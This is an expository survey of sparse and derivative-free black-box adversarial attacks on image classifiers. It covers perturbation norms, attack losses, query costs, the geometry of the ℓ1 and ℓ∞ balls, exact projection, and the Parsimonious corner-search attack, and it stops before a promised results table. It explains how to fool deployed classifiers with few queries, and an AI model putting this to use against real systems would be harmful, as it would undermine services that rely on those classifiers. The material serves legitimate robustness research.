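# Sparse adversarial perturbations and derivative-free black-box attacks

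## Black-box attacks as an optimisation problem

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered version. In the standard case, an attacker makes small changes to some or all of the pixel values in an image of a dog, so that a person still sees a dog but the classifier reports a cat. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing the effect in image classifiers. Researchers construct such attacks to measure robustness. A successful attack shows that a change of a given size is enough to fool the classifier, which puts an upper bound on its robustness. A failed attack shows much less, because a stronger one might have succeeded.

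A black-box attack uses only the classifier's outputs. The attacker submits an input, reads the output, changes the input and submits it again. Each submission is a query, and an attack's efficiency depends mainly on how many queries it needs. Many of the perturbations that such attacks find are sparse, meaning that they change only a few of the numbers in the input. The attacker does not know beforehand which numbers these are, and so cannot simply shorten the search by restricting it to, say, ten numbers instead of thousands.

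### Access and aims

A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and weights, so can compute the gradient of a loss with respect to the input, which is the list of slopes for how fast the loss rises or falls as each input number changes. A score-based black-box attacker cannot compute gradients and sees only the confidence score of every class. A label-only (or decision-based) attacker sees only the winning class. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) draws these distinctions and uses scores, as do most derivative-free attacks, which optimise using function values only. They use scores because scores shift as the input changes, which helps the attacker find useful changes, whereas the label stays the same until another class wins.

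Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, add a harder "no-box" setting, in which the attacker cannot query the target and has to hope that examples built against another model also fool it. They argue that the black-box setting is the realistic one, since most deployed systems keep their internals private but an image-classification app lets anyone submit an image. This argument is stronger for attacks that need only labels than for attacks that need scores, because an app can withhold its scores and show only the top label.

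Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular label, t, that the attacker chose in advance. Carlini and Wagner treat the untargeted attack as strictly less powerful. Because the choice of t matters a good deal, they report results for the easiest target, the hardest one and a random one. A method's success rate on untargeted attacks therefore does not show how well it would do on targeted ones.

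### The constrained problem

Write x₀ for the original input, a vector of n numbers, or coordinates, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A 28-by-28 grey image has n = 784. A 32-by-32 colour image has three numbers per pixel, so n = 3,072. The perturbation δ is the vector that the attacker adds to x₀. The attacker then has to solve

minimise f(x₀ + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x₀ + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

Here f is a loss that falls as the classifier comes closer to a mistake, ‖δ‖ₚ measures the perturbation's size, and ε is the budget, the largest size allowed. The last condition keeps the perturbed image valid. *A derivative-free method for structured optimization problems* (Cristofari and Rinaldi, 2020) and *Frank-Wolfe and friends* (Bomze, Rinaldi and Zeffiro, 2021) call this a maximum allowable attack. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*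 (2025) poses the same problem with the sign reversed, so the attacker maximises the network's training loss within the same kind of limit.

An older formulation has no budget. As Carlini and Wagner recount, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest δ, by Euclidean length, that makes the classifier return a chosen label. The condition on the label is very hard to handle directly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a loss, trying different weights until they found the smallest perturbation that worked. ZOO keeps this weighted form for black-box attacks, where trying different weights takes many queries because each one requires another run.

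Fixing ε removes that search if there is a reason to choose a particular value. Cristofari and Rinaldi selected ε for their experiments by trying up to 20 values, and a query count at the selected value excludes the queries used in the other trials. A minimum-norm attack also gives a distance for every image, while a constrained attack shows only whether it succeeded within ε. The constrained problem does not favour perturbations smaller than ε. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, observe that projected gradient descent, a standard white-box constrained attack, tends to finish on or near the boundary of the allowed set, which results in large distortion.

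### Measuring the perturbation

Three measures of size recur in this literature:

- ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|, the sum of the absolute changes
- ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest single change
- ‖δ‖₀ = the number of coordinates with δᵢ ≠ 0

The four-coordinate perturbation δ = (0.3, 0, −0.1, 0) has an ℓ1 norm of 0.4, an ℓ∞ norm of 0.3 and an ℓ0 norm of 2. The perturbation (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) has the same ℓ1 norm, but an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ0 norm of 4. An ℓ1 budget of 0.4 therefore allows both. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 allows only the second, which spreads the change over every coordinate, while an ℓ0 budget of 2 allows only the first, which changes just two coordinates.

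ℓ0 is not strictly a norm, since doubling every entry of δ leaves the ℓ0 value unchanged, and the set of perturbations with at most k non-zero entries is not convex. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ limits give convex sets with flat faces and corners, and several attacks use the corners directly.

Carlini and Wagner count a pixel in a colour image as changed if any of its three colour values differs, so 50 changed pixels can mean anything from 50 to 150 changed coordinates. Croce and colleagues run their attack with both pixel and coordinate counts and warn that the two are not directly comparable. Neither count measures what a person would notice. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity, and they use the norms because earlier work did.

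The choice of norm also affects how hard it is to keep the altered image within its valid range. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the budget and the range combine into one interval per coordinate. For example, if a pixel has the value 0.95 and ε is 0.1, its change can lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.05. Each coordinate's limits are independent of the rest, and Ughi, Abrol and Tanner (2020) exploit this in *An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks* by optimising over one small batch of coordinates at a time. Under an ℓ1 budget, how much one coordinate can change depends on the changes to the others. Cristofari and Rinaldi handle the range separately, with a substitution that Carlini and Wagner had used: they write each coordinate of the altered image as (1 + tanh ζᵢ)/2, which lies between 0 and 1 for any real ζᵢ.

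### The attack loss

The attacker has to be able to compute f from the scores. Let s₀ be the score that the classifier gives to the original class at some input z, and s* the highest score among all the other classes. Cristofari and Rinaldi take their untargeted loss from ZOO:

f(z) = max{log s₀ − log s*, −χ}.

The constant χ ≥ 0 is a safety margin for attackers who want the wrong class to win clearly. Cristofari and Rinaldi set it to zero, and then the loss cannot fall below zero. With three classes A, B and C, where A is the original label, it behaves like this (natural logarithms):

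| Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | log s₀ − log s* | Loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.25 | 1.25 | A |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.22 | A |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | tie |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.22 | 0 | B |

The loss reaches zero when B ties with A, which is where the label changes, and stays at zero beyond that point. An attacker who sees a loss of zero can stop querying, unless A and B are exactly tied.

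Chen and colleagues call the logarithm essential in the ZOO paper, because a well-trained network often puts nearly all its confidence on one class. Suppose the scores are 0.999, 0.0009 and 0.0001, and a small change moves them to 0.998, 0.0019 and 0.0001. The difference between the top two scores falls only from 0.998 to 0.996, but the difference between their logarithms falls from 7.01 to 6.26, which is a much clearer sign of progress. Networks usually produce their scores by a softmax, which exponentiates the raw outputs of the last layer (the logits) and divides by their sum. The sum cancels when one logarithm is subtracted from the other, so log s₀ − log s* is the difference between two logits. A black-box attacker with accurate scores therefore recovers the same margin that Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack reads from inside the network.

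For a targeted attack with target score sₜ, the loss is max{log(highest score among the other classes) − log sₜ, −χ}.

Other papers use different losses, and zero does not always mark success. For untargeted attacks, Croce and colleagues use the margin s₀ − s* without a floor, so any negative value means a wrong label. For targeted attacks, Ughi and colleagues take the logarithm of the sum of all the other scores and subtract log sₜ. If the target class scores 0.40 and the other two classes score 0.35 and 0.25, the attack has succeeded, but this loss is log(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41.

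### What a gradient costs in queries

With a loss in hand, the obvious plan is to imitate a white-box attack and estimate the gradient by finite differences. The attacker queries x₀ once, raises the first coordinate by a small step h, queries again and divides the change in the loss by h. If the loss goes from 1.2500 to 1.2497 when h is 0.001, the slope in that coordinate is about −0.3, and raising the coordinate further should help. Repeating this for every coordinate gives the whole gradient, at a cost of one query for the starting point and one for each coordinate:

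n + 1 queries per gradient.

Estimating a gradient by forward differences takes n + 1 queries for an image with n pixel values, which is 785 for a 28-by-28 grey image and 3,073 for a 32-by-32 colour image. Central differences, which step both up and down from each coordinate, are more accurate but need 2n queries. For larger inputs, the ZOO paper gives central-difference counts of 24,576 for a 64-by-64 colour image and 536,406 for the 299-by-299 images used by Inception-v3. At ten milliseconds per query, run one after another, a single Inception-v3 gradient takes about an hour and a half, and an attack by gradient descent may need hundreds of gradients.

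The accuracy of the slope estimates matters less. Chen and colleagues get high success rates with rough estimates, and note that even the signs of the slopes can be enough for an attack. However, *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) warns that if the step h is too small, noise in the system can swamp the difference between the two function values.

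The number of queries is harder to reduce. An attacker can get a crude gradient estimate from two queries by stepping in a random direction, which changes all the coordinates at once. But Liu and colleagues show that the mean squared error of this estimate, relative to the squared length of the true gradient, grows in proportion to n, and that shrinking the step does not remove it. Averaging over b random directions divides the error by b, so holding it at a fixed fraction of the gradient requires b to grow with n, which eliminates the saving in queries.

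The query limits that researchers impose are too low for estimating gradients by forward differences. Ughi and colleagues allow 3,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour images, which is too few for even one gradient. Croce and colleagues allow 10,000 on ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, where one gradient takes 150,529. The number of variables can also be too large for general-purpose derivative-free software. Liu and colleagues mention that the SciPy version of COBYLA, a well-known solver, accepts at most 65,536 variables, fewer than an ImageNet photograph of this size has.

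Every practical black-box attack has to avoid querying the model for all n coordinates at every step. It can update a few coordinates at a time, move them in blocks, or test only corner points of the allowed set. It can also assume that the loss depends on only a few coordinates, so that its gradient has few non-zero entries. Liu and colleagues cite methods that, under this assumption, need a number of queries that grows with a power of log n instead of n. Whether image classifiers have such sparse gradients has to be tested empirically.

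### Comparing attacks

The basic measure is the success rate, which is the share of correctly classified inputs for which an attack finds a perturbation within the budget and query limit. Some papers instead report robust error, which is the share of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong after the attack, including those it already got wrong. If a classifier is right on 75% of images and an attack succeeds on 80% of those, the success rate is 80% and the robust error is 85%.

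Papers usually report the success rate along with the mean and median number of queries over the successful attacks. The mean and median can differ greatly. In one of Croce and colleagues' experiments, every attack succeeded, with a mean of 171 queries and a median of 25, so a minority of images accounted for most of the queries.

The mean query count over successful runs can also fall because an attack fails more often. Liu and colleagues list the queries that projected gradient descent with estimated gradients needed to fool Inception-v3 on six images: 7,640, 150, 130, 50, 210 and 5,830. The mean is 2,335 and the median 180. If they had stopped each run at 1,000 queries, the method would have failed on two images, and the mean over its successes would have been 135, about one seventeenth of the original mean. Counting each failure as 1,000 queries gives a mean of 423, which is still too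 low because the two failed images needed far more than that.

The ranking of methods can therefore depend on the metric used. *Curvature-Aware Derivative-Free Optimization* (2021) compares attacks on handwritten digits under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, and its own method, CARS, needs the fewest queries on successful attacks but has the second-highest success rate. A fair comparison also requires perturbations of similar size. In Liu and colleagues' table, the projected gradient method is the quickest on every image, but its perturbations have Euclidean lengths between 35 and 173. ZO-AdaMM is slower, needing 540 to 53,300 queries, but its perturbations have lengths between 4 and 9.

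A curve of success rate against queries avoids most of these problems because it shows failures and slow successes together. Cristofari and Rinaldi plot such curves, but their horizontal axis counts simplex gradients, each equal to n + 1 function evaluations. Their limit is 100 simplex gradients, or 307,300 queries for a CIFAR-10 image, which is about a hundred times the limit Ughi and colleagues set on the same dataset. An attack that looks very fast on that axis can still need thousands of queries per image.

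## What the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ limits do to the solution

A full gradient gives the attacker a slope for every coordinate. Under an ℓ1 limit, the best small step may change only one coordinate, because the corners of the allowed set lie on the coordinate axes. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the best step uses the signs of all the slopes, because each corner of that set changes every coordinate by the maximum amount.

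### The two balls as convex hulls

The ball of a norm is the set of all perturbations whose norm is within the budget ε. With two coordinates, the ℓ1 ball is a diamond with corners (ε, 0), (−ε, 0), (0, ε) and (0, −ε), and the ℓ∞ ball is a square with corners (±ε, ±ε). Each ball is the convex hull of its corners, which is the set of all their convex combinations. A convex combination is a weighted sum whose weights are non-negative and add to one. Papers that build attacks from these corners call the corners atoms.

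With n coordinates, the ℓ1 ball has 2n atoms, ±εeᵢ, where eᵢ is the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The ℓ∞ ball has 2ⁿ atoms, one for every way of choosing +ε or −ε in each coordinate. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 coordinates, so the ℓ1 ball has 6,144 atoms and the ℓ∞ ball has 2³⁰⁷², a number with 925 digits. An attacker could try every ℓ1 atom with thousands of queries, but there are far too many ℓ∞ atoms to list.

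In the ℓ1 ball, each atom's weight is the absolute value of its coordinate divided by the budget. With a budget of 0.4, for example, the perturbation (0.3, 0, −0.1, 0) is 0.75 times the atom (0.4, 0, 0, 0) plus 0.25 times the atom (0, 0, −0.4, 0). If the perturbation doesn't use the whole budget, the remaining weight is split equally between two opposite atoms, which cancel.

Any perturbation δ in the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε is a weighted average of the ball's corners, the points where every coordinate is +ε or −ε. To find the weights, consider a threshold that moves from −ε to ε. Each threshold value gives the corner with +ε wherever δᵢ is above the threshold and −ε elsewhere, and a corner's weight is the fraction of the threshold's range that produces it. For example, with ε = 0.1, the perturbation (0.1, 0.05, 0, −0.05) is the equally weighted average of four corners, with signs (+, +, +, +),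 (+, +, +, −), (+, +, −, −) and (+, −, −, −).

Attackers can use other norms, and *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) covers the whole ℓp family. For p strictly between 1 and infinity, the ball is round, so every point on its surface is an extreme point and there is no finite list of atoms.

### Minimising a linear loss

For a small perturbation δ, the loss is roughly f(x₀) + g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ, where g is the gradient at x₀. At a convex combination of atoms, this linear function equals the weighted average of its values at the atoms, which cannot be lower than the lowest of those values. Some atom therefore always minimises the function, so it is enough to check the atoms, as *Quantum Algorithms for Projection-Free Sparse Convex Optimization* (2025) points out for convex hulls in general.

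Under the ℓ1 limit, the atom ±εeᵢ changes the linear loss by ±εgᵢ. The best choice spends the whole budget on the coordinate with the steepest slope and moves it against the sign of that slope. This lowers the loss by ε max |gᵢ|. Under the ℓ∞ limit, each coordinate can move by up to ε regardless of the others. Every coordinate with a non-zero slope moves by the full ε against the sign of its slope, which lowers the loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). A coordinate with zero slope can take any value within the limit.

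Take n = 4 and g = (−3, 2, 0, 0.5):

| Limit | Minimiser | Change in the linear loss | Coordinates changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, ε = 0.4 | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | −1.2 | 1 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, any, −0.1) | −0.55 | 3 or 4 |

Every version of the ℓ∞ solution also satisfies the ℓ1 budget of 0.4, but it changes the loss less than half as much as the ℓ1 solution because it uses part of that budget on shallow slopes. The ℓ1 solution instead makes a single change, four times as large as any in the ℓ∞ solution. If two slopes had tied for steepest, any split of the budget between them would have been equally good, so a sparse solution exists under the ℓ1 limit but isn't always the only one.

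*Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* shows the same contrast in one-step attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The fast gradient sign method, which takes the ℓ∞ solution above, changed an average of 3,071.9 of the 3,072 coordinates, while one step to an ℓ1 atom changed exactly one.

A real loss is curved, so its slopes change as the input moves. Suppose that in the example the first coordinate's slope drops from 3 to 1 in size once it has moved by 0.2. The attacker then does better to move the second coordinate by the remaining 0.2, and the solution becomes (0.2, −0.2, 0, 0). Frank–Wolfe methods handle curvature by solving the linear problem again at each new point and moving part of the way towards the corner that solves it. Braun, Carderera and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Gradient Methods*, note that most such algorithms add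 at most one corner per iteration. Starting from zero under an ℓ1 limit, k steps can therefore change at most k coordinates, whereas under an ℓ∞ limit the first step can change them all.

### Three meanings of "sparse"

Papers on these attacks use the word "sparse" for three things. A sparse perturbation changes few coordinates, a sparse combination gives non-zero weight to few atoms, and a sparse gradient has few non-zero entries. These kinds of sparsity often occur together under an ℓ1 limit, so it is easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

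A corner of the ℓ∞ ball separates them most clearly. It is a single atom, so as a combination it could not be sparser, yet it changes every coordinate. It is also the unique minimiser of a linear loss only when every slope is non-zero, which is the opposite of a sparse gradient. Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022), in *SAIF*, make the same observation about the first Frank–Wolfe attack, which limited only the ℓ∞ norm and so produced perturbations that were not sparse. Using few atoms does not make the right one easy to identify either. Picking out one of the 6,144 ℓ1 atoms takes 13 yes-or-no answers, while picking out one ℓ∞ corner takes 3,072, one for the sign of each coordinate. (This measures description and not queries, since a score carries more information than a yes or no.)

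If the loss has only non-zero slopes, the point (0.1, 0, 0, 0) in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 is a sparse perturbation without the other two. It is the average of all eight corners that begin with +0.1 (2ⁿ⁻¹ corners when there are n coordinates), but also of just two corners, (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1). The number of atoms therefore depends on which combination the attacker uses. In either ball, a perturbation that changes k coordinates can always be written with at most k + 2 atoms, so a small support implies that a short combination exists, though a solver may be using a longer one. The converse is false, because a corner of the ℓ∞ ball is a single atom but changes every coordinate.

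A loss can have a sparse gradient everywhere and still lead to a dense attack. For example, the gradient of the artificial loss f(δ) = −min(δ₁, …, δₙ) has a single non-zero entry wherever one coordinate is strictly the smallest. But the loss cannot drop below zero if any coordinate stays at zero, so the best use of an ℓ1 budget of 0.4 over four coordinates is (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which requires four atoms, one per coordinate. The perturbation becomes dense because the non-zero gradient entry keeps moving to a different coordinate as the attack proceeds.

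### Carathéodory's theorem

By Carathéodory's theorem, any point in the convex hull of a set in n dimensions is a convex combination of at most n + 1 points of that set. The ℓ∞ ball of a CIFAR-10 image has 2³⁰⁷² corners, but any point in the ball is a convex combination of at most 3,073 of them. The sliding threshold gives one such combination, since it passes at most n different values of δᵢ and so produces at most n + 1 corners.

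Cristofari and Rinaldi use the theorem to explain why solutions need only a small share of the atoms when there are far more atoms than dimensions, as there are for the ℓ∞ ball. The ℓ1 ball has only 2n atoms, and the theorem cuts the number needed by only about half. They attribute the ℓ1 ball's sparse solutions to its structure instead, as in the linear example.

The theorem is of little help to an attacker. A combination of n + 1 atoms is small compared with 2ⁿ, but a full gradient takes just as many queries. The theorem also does not identify the atoms, which differ from point to point, or limit how many coordinates their combination changes. The bound of n + 1 usually cannot be improved. The combinations of any fixed set of k atoms fill a region of at most k − 1 dimensions, and there are finitely many such regions, so together they have no volume unless k reaches n + 1. A point drawn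 at random from either ball therefore needs all n + 1 atoms with probability one. If good attacks use fewer, it must be because the loss favours the exceptional points that need fewer atoms.

Fewer atoms can be enough if an approximation will do. Braun and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the number of atoms and the error. We can bound the error by drawing k atoms at random, using the target point's weights as probabilities, and averaging them. Every atom in the ℓ1 ball has Euclidean length ε, so the mean squared distance between the average and the target is at most ε²/k for any n.

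This bound is loose for attacks. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) uses an ℓ1 budget of 12 for CIFAR-10 images, and with 100 atoms the bound gives an error of up to 1.2. The paper also gives 0.5 as the standard budget for attacks limited by Euclidean length, so the approximation error could be more than twice the size of a change that researchers already regard as a full attack. Bringing the bound down to 0.5 takes 576 atoms.

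### The ℓ1 ball inside the valid range

None of the 6,144 atoms of the ℓ1 ball with ε = 12 gives a valid image. Each atom changes one coordinate by 12, but every coordinate of the altered image has to stay between 0 and 1. A coordinate with value xᵢ can therefore rise by at most 1 − xᵢ or fall by at most xᵢ, and neither amount can exceed 1. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) accordingly describes the usual ℓ1 attack on images as having a built-in cap of 1 on each coordinate. With this cap, an attack that uses the full budget has to change at least 12 coordinates.

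The ℓ∞ ball is much less affected, since it remains a box with corners that are easy to describe. The ℓ1 ball gets a new set of corners. On an all-black image, the corners that use the full budget of 12 are those that raise 12 coordinates from 0 to 1, and there are more than 10³³ ways to choose those 12 from 3,072. The short list of 2n atoms that made the ℓ1 ball attractive no longer describes the allowed set, so a solver that works from those atoms has to handle the range separately.

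To find the steepest-descent step, Croce and Hein solve the linear problem over the intersection of the ℓ1 ball and the valid range. They do this greedily, starting with the coordinate that has the steepest slope and moving each in turn as far as its room allows in the direction that lowers the loss, until the budget runs out. In the four-coordinate example, with x₀ = (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.6) and the same ℓ1 budget of 0.4, the first coordinate should rise but has room for only 0.1. The remaining 0.3 goes to the second coordinate, which should fall and has room for 0.5. The solution is (0.1, −0.3, 0, 0), which lowers the linear loss by 0.9 instead of the 1.2 possible without the range limit. So the valid range can exclude a corner of the ℓ1 ball even when ε is well below 1. Imtiaz and colleagues use a related rule to choose which coordinates to attack. They optimise a mask with entries between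 0 and 1 that sum to at most k, and each linear step sets up to k entries to 1, choosing those with the most negative slopes.

Croce and Hein compute the expected number of coordinates the greedy step changes in a random image whose coordinates are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, with no slope equal to zero. For ε = 12 and about 3,000 coordinates, the expected number is 24.67. Each coordinate has room for a change of 0.5 on average, so using up 12 takes about 24 coordinates, and the last one usually has some room left over, which accounts for the other 0.67. Croce and Hein also prove a lower bound of (⌊3ε⌋ + 1)/2, which is 18.5 here, and recommend 2ε as a rough guide.

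The calculation assumes an image of uniform noise, which real images don't resemble. In a handwritten digit, a black background pixel can be brightened all the way to white but cannot be darkened, so the number of changed coordinates depends heavily on the signs of the gradient. The calculation still gives a useful sense of scale. With a budget of 12, even a perfectly linear loss leads to a perturbation of around 25 coordinates rather than one.

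Croce and Hein's white-box attack, ℓ1-APGD, starts by updating a fifth of the 3,072 coordinates, about 614, because changing only 25 at a time would make progress too slow for the number of iterations they allow. It then reduces that number according to how many coordinates the best perturbation so far has changed. Near the end, the updates change about 2ε coordinates on average, although nothing in the method forces this. The most useful number of coordinates to change in one step therefore differs from the number changed in a good final perturbation.

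Projected gradient methods take a step and, if it leaves the allowed set, move to the nearest allowed point. Earlier ℓ1 attacks only approximated that point, by projecting onto the ℓ1 ball and then clipping each coordinate to the valid range. Clipping can leave part of the ℓ1 budget unused. Suppose a step from the same x₀ proposes the change (0.6, −0.4, 0, 0). Projecting onto the ℓ1 ball of radius 0.4 shrinks each non-zero change by 0.3, giving (0.3, −0.1, 0, 0). Clipping then reduces the first change to 0.1, so the final change is (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0), which uses only half the budget.

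The exact projection applies both limits at once. If the step proposes a change vᵢ in coordinate i, and rᵢ is the room in that direction, the projected change keeps the sign of vᵢ and has size

max{0, min{|vᵢ| − λ, rᵢ}}.

The number λ is zero if the clipped step already fits the budget. Otherwise, it is the value that makes the sizes add up to ε. In the example, λ is 0.1, and the projection returns (0.1, −0.3, 0, 0), which uses the whole budget. Croce and Hein show that finding λ takes on the order of n log n operations, about the same as an ordinary ℓ1 projection. The calculation requires no queries because it uses only the image and the proposed step.

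"Mind the Box" proves that projecting onto the ℓ1 ball and then clipping to the valid pixel range never gives a larger ℓ1 norm than projecting exactly onto the intersection of the two sets, and under mild conditions gives a strictly smaller one. Older attacks that use the two-stage method therefore have trouble reaching parts of the allowed set. In the paper's simulations, the norm shrank most for updates that changed fewer than 50 coordinates, where the two-stage point landed far inside the ball. SLIDE, an earlier attack, falls in this range because it updates 31 coordinates at a time. Using the exact projection improved almost every attack tested. Clipping also worked poorly in a black-box attack based on random search, so the paper replaced it with the exact projection there too. An ℓ1 attack that fails after clipping may have failed because it could not use its full budget, so such failures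 are weak evidence of robustness.

### The argument that sparsity saves queries

Cristofari and Rinaldi expect a solver that keeps only a few atoms to reduce the loss substantially within a small number of function evaluations when the solution is sparse. As an argument about attacks on classifiers, this needs three premises:

1. A successful attack with a small support exists.
2. The attacker can find its support with fewer queries than it takes to measure all n coordinates.
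3. The saving is larger than what methods that ignore sparsity achieve.

The linear ℓ1 solution makes it plausible that a sparse attack exists, but real losses are curved, and the attack has to succeed within the budget on most images. Shirian and colleagues stress that an ℓ1 budget limits the total change but not how an attack distributes it, so the success of ℓ1 attacks does not by itself show that sparse ones would succeed. Assuming that a successful sparse attack exists is more demanding under an ℓ∞ limit. Changing only k coordinates lowers a linear loss by at most ε times the sum of the k steepest slopes, and when ε is 8/255 the attacker gives up a lot by leaving the other coordinates unchanged. Assuming only that a successful attack with few atoms exists does not help, because any successful attack at a corner of the ℓ∞ ball satisfies that assumption while changing every coordinate.

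An attacker who knows that a small support exists must still find it. Testing each ℓ1 atom separately takes 2n queries, nearly twice as many as a forward-difference gradient, and testing every support of 12 coordinates is infeasible. The attacker needs the loss to have some structure. *Lectures on Optimization* (Chewi, 2026) gives a lower bound on the queries needed when there is little structure to use. Suppose an attacker knows only that the loss changes by at most L times the largest coordinate change. To guarantee a value within τ of the minimum over the cube [0, 1]ⁿ, where τ is less than L/2, any deterministic method that uses only function values needs at least ⌊L/(2τ)⌋ⁿ queries. With L = 1 and τ = 0.1 this is 5ⁿ, or nearly ten million for ten coordinates. The bound describes the worst case over all such losses, and a classifier's loss may be far easier to minimize. A sparse gradient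 would help, but a small support does not imply one. In the four-coordinate example, the best ℓ1 attack would still change a single coordinate if all four slopes were non-zero.

A sparse attack should be compared with dense attacks as well as with gradient estimation, because a dense attack can also avoid measuring every coordinate, by changing many at once and keeping the changes that lower the loss. Suppose a sparse method fools a CIFAR-10 classifier in 900 queries, including those used to set the values after finding the support. This is less than a third of the queries needed for one forward-difference gradient, but if a dense method succeeds on as many images in 300 queries under the same norm limit, using sparsity has not saved the attacker any queries.

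## Searching the corners of the ℓ∞ ball

Under an ℓ∞ limit, several black-box attacks try only perturbations in which every coordinate is +ε or −ε. The attacker then chooses only a sign for each coordinate, so the search is discrete. With n coordinates, these perturbations are the 2ⁿ corners of the ℓ∞ ball, but one query can test a change of sign in a whole block of coordinates. The best-known attacks of this kind are Parsimonious, SignHunter and the Square Attack, all from 2019. They needed about 200 to 700 queries on average to fool Inception-v3, whereas estimating a single gradient of that model by forward differences takes 268,204 queries.

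### The corner assumption

These attacks assume that if a successful perturbation exists within the budget, there is also one at a corner. A linear loss always has a minimiser at a corner. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that projected gradient descent (PGD) solves such a linear problem at each step. They ran PGD to convergence on a CIFAR-10 classifier with ε = 8/255 and found that most coordinates finished at +ε or −ε, with similar results on ImageNet. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, also observe that successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually have the value ±ε in every coordinate, except where the valid pixel range limits the change.

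The PGD result shows that strong attacks exist at or near corners, which is what a black-box attacker needs, but it doesn't show that strong attacks have to be there. Each PGD step moves every coordinate by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of its slope, and clips it at the limit. A coordinate whose slope keeps its sign will therefore reach the limit even if the slope is tiny and the coordinate hardly matters.

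The assumption can fail when the loss is curved. Suppose there are two coordinates, ε is 0.1, and the classifier misclassifies the input only when δ₁ is at least 0.08 and δ₂ is between −0.05 and 0.05. The perturbation (0.1, 0) succeeds, but all four corners fail because δ₂ is either −0.1 or 0.1 at each of them.

Ughi and colleagues found that corner searches lose their advantage when ε is very small, and that an attack that fits a linear model to the loss does as well or better. This is surprising because the loss is closer to linear over a smaller ball, which should make the assumption safer. The corner searches may do worse because an attack with a small budget can get fewer signs wrong and still succeed, and they don't get enough signs right within the query limit. The restriction to corners is probably not the cause, since a linear model's minimiser over a box is also a corner.

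### The Parsimonious attack

Moon and colleagues describe each corner by a set S, which contains the coordinates that take the value +ε. All the others take −ε. The value of a set is

F(S) = L(x₀ + ε Σ_{i∈S} eᵢ − ε Σ_{i∉S} eᵢ),

where L is the network's training loss for the correct label. The attacker wants to make F as large as possible. Adding coordinate i to S moves it from −ε to +ε, and the resulting change in F is the coordinate's marginal gain.

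F is submodular if a coordinate's marginal gain never increases as S grows. In symbols, for any sets A ⊆ B and any coordinate i outside B,

F(A ∪ {i}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {i}) − F(B).

Greedy methods work well on submodular functions because the gain from adding an element can't grow as the set grows. With a linear loss, the gain of coordinate i is always 2εgᵢ, whatever else is in S, so this condition holds with equality. With a curved loss it may not hold. Moon and colleagues give a counterexample that uses the ordinary logistic loss, log(1 + exp(δ₁ + δ₂)), with two coordinates and ε = 1. Moving δ₂ from −1 to +1 raises the loss by 0.57 if δ₁ is −1, but by 1.43 if δ₁ is already +1.

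For a non-negative submodular F, local search finds a set for which F, evaluated on either the set or its complement, is at least a third of its maximum. Moon and colleagues extend this guarantee to approximately submodular functions by subtracting a penalty, which is a measure of how far F departs from submodularity times a factor that grows with the square of the number of coordinates. If the set found and the best set each contain half of a CIFAR-10 image's coordinates and share half of their members, this factor is about 2.4 million, so even a slight departure makes the guarantee worthless. In experiments on 100 CIFAR-10 images, though, local search over corners reached slightly higher losses than white-box PGD.

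The local search alternates between insertion and deletion. Insertion goes as follows:

1. Measure the marginal gain of every coordinate outside S, using one query each, and sort the coordinates by gain.
2. Take the coordinate with the largest recorded gain and measure its gain again, since S may have changed.
3. If the new gain is positive and still at least as large as the next one on the list, add the coordinate to S. If it is still the largest but isn't positive, stop. Otherwise, return the coordinate to the list with its new gain.
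4. Repeat from step 2.

Deletion applies the same procedure to coordinates already in S, moving them back to −ε when this raises the loss. Measuring only the top of the list avoids most of the queries that a plain greedy search would make. The shortcut is exact for a submodular function, because an old gain can only overestimate the current one. For a real classifier, the search may overlook a coordinate whose gain has grown.

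Even one query per coordinate is too many for a photograph, so the attack begins with square blocks and gives every coordinate in a block the same sign. On CIFAR-10 the first blocks are 4 by 4 pixels, with a separate sign for each colour channel, for a total of 192 blocks. On ImageNet the attack also starts with 192 blocks, each 32 by 32 on a 256-by-256 grid, and stretches the result to fit the image. It processes 64 blocks at a time so that it can start changing signs before it has measured every block. After one round of insertion and deletion, it splits each block into four smaller blocks that keep its sign, then searches again. Most attacks finish before they reach the finest blocks.

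Moon and colleagues report these results:

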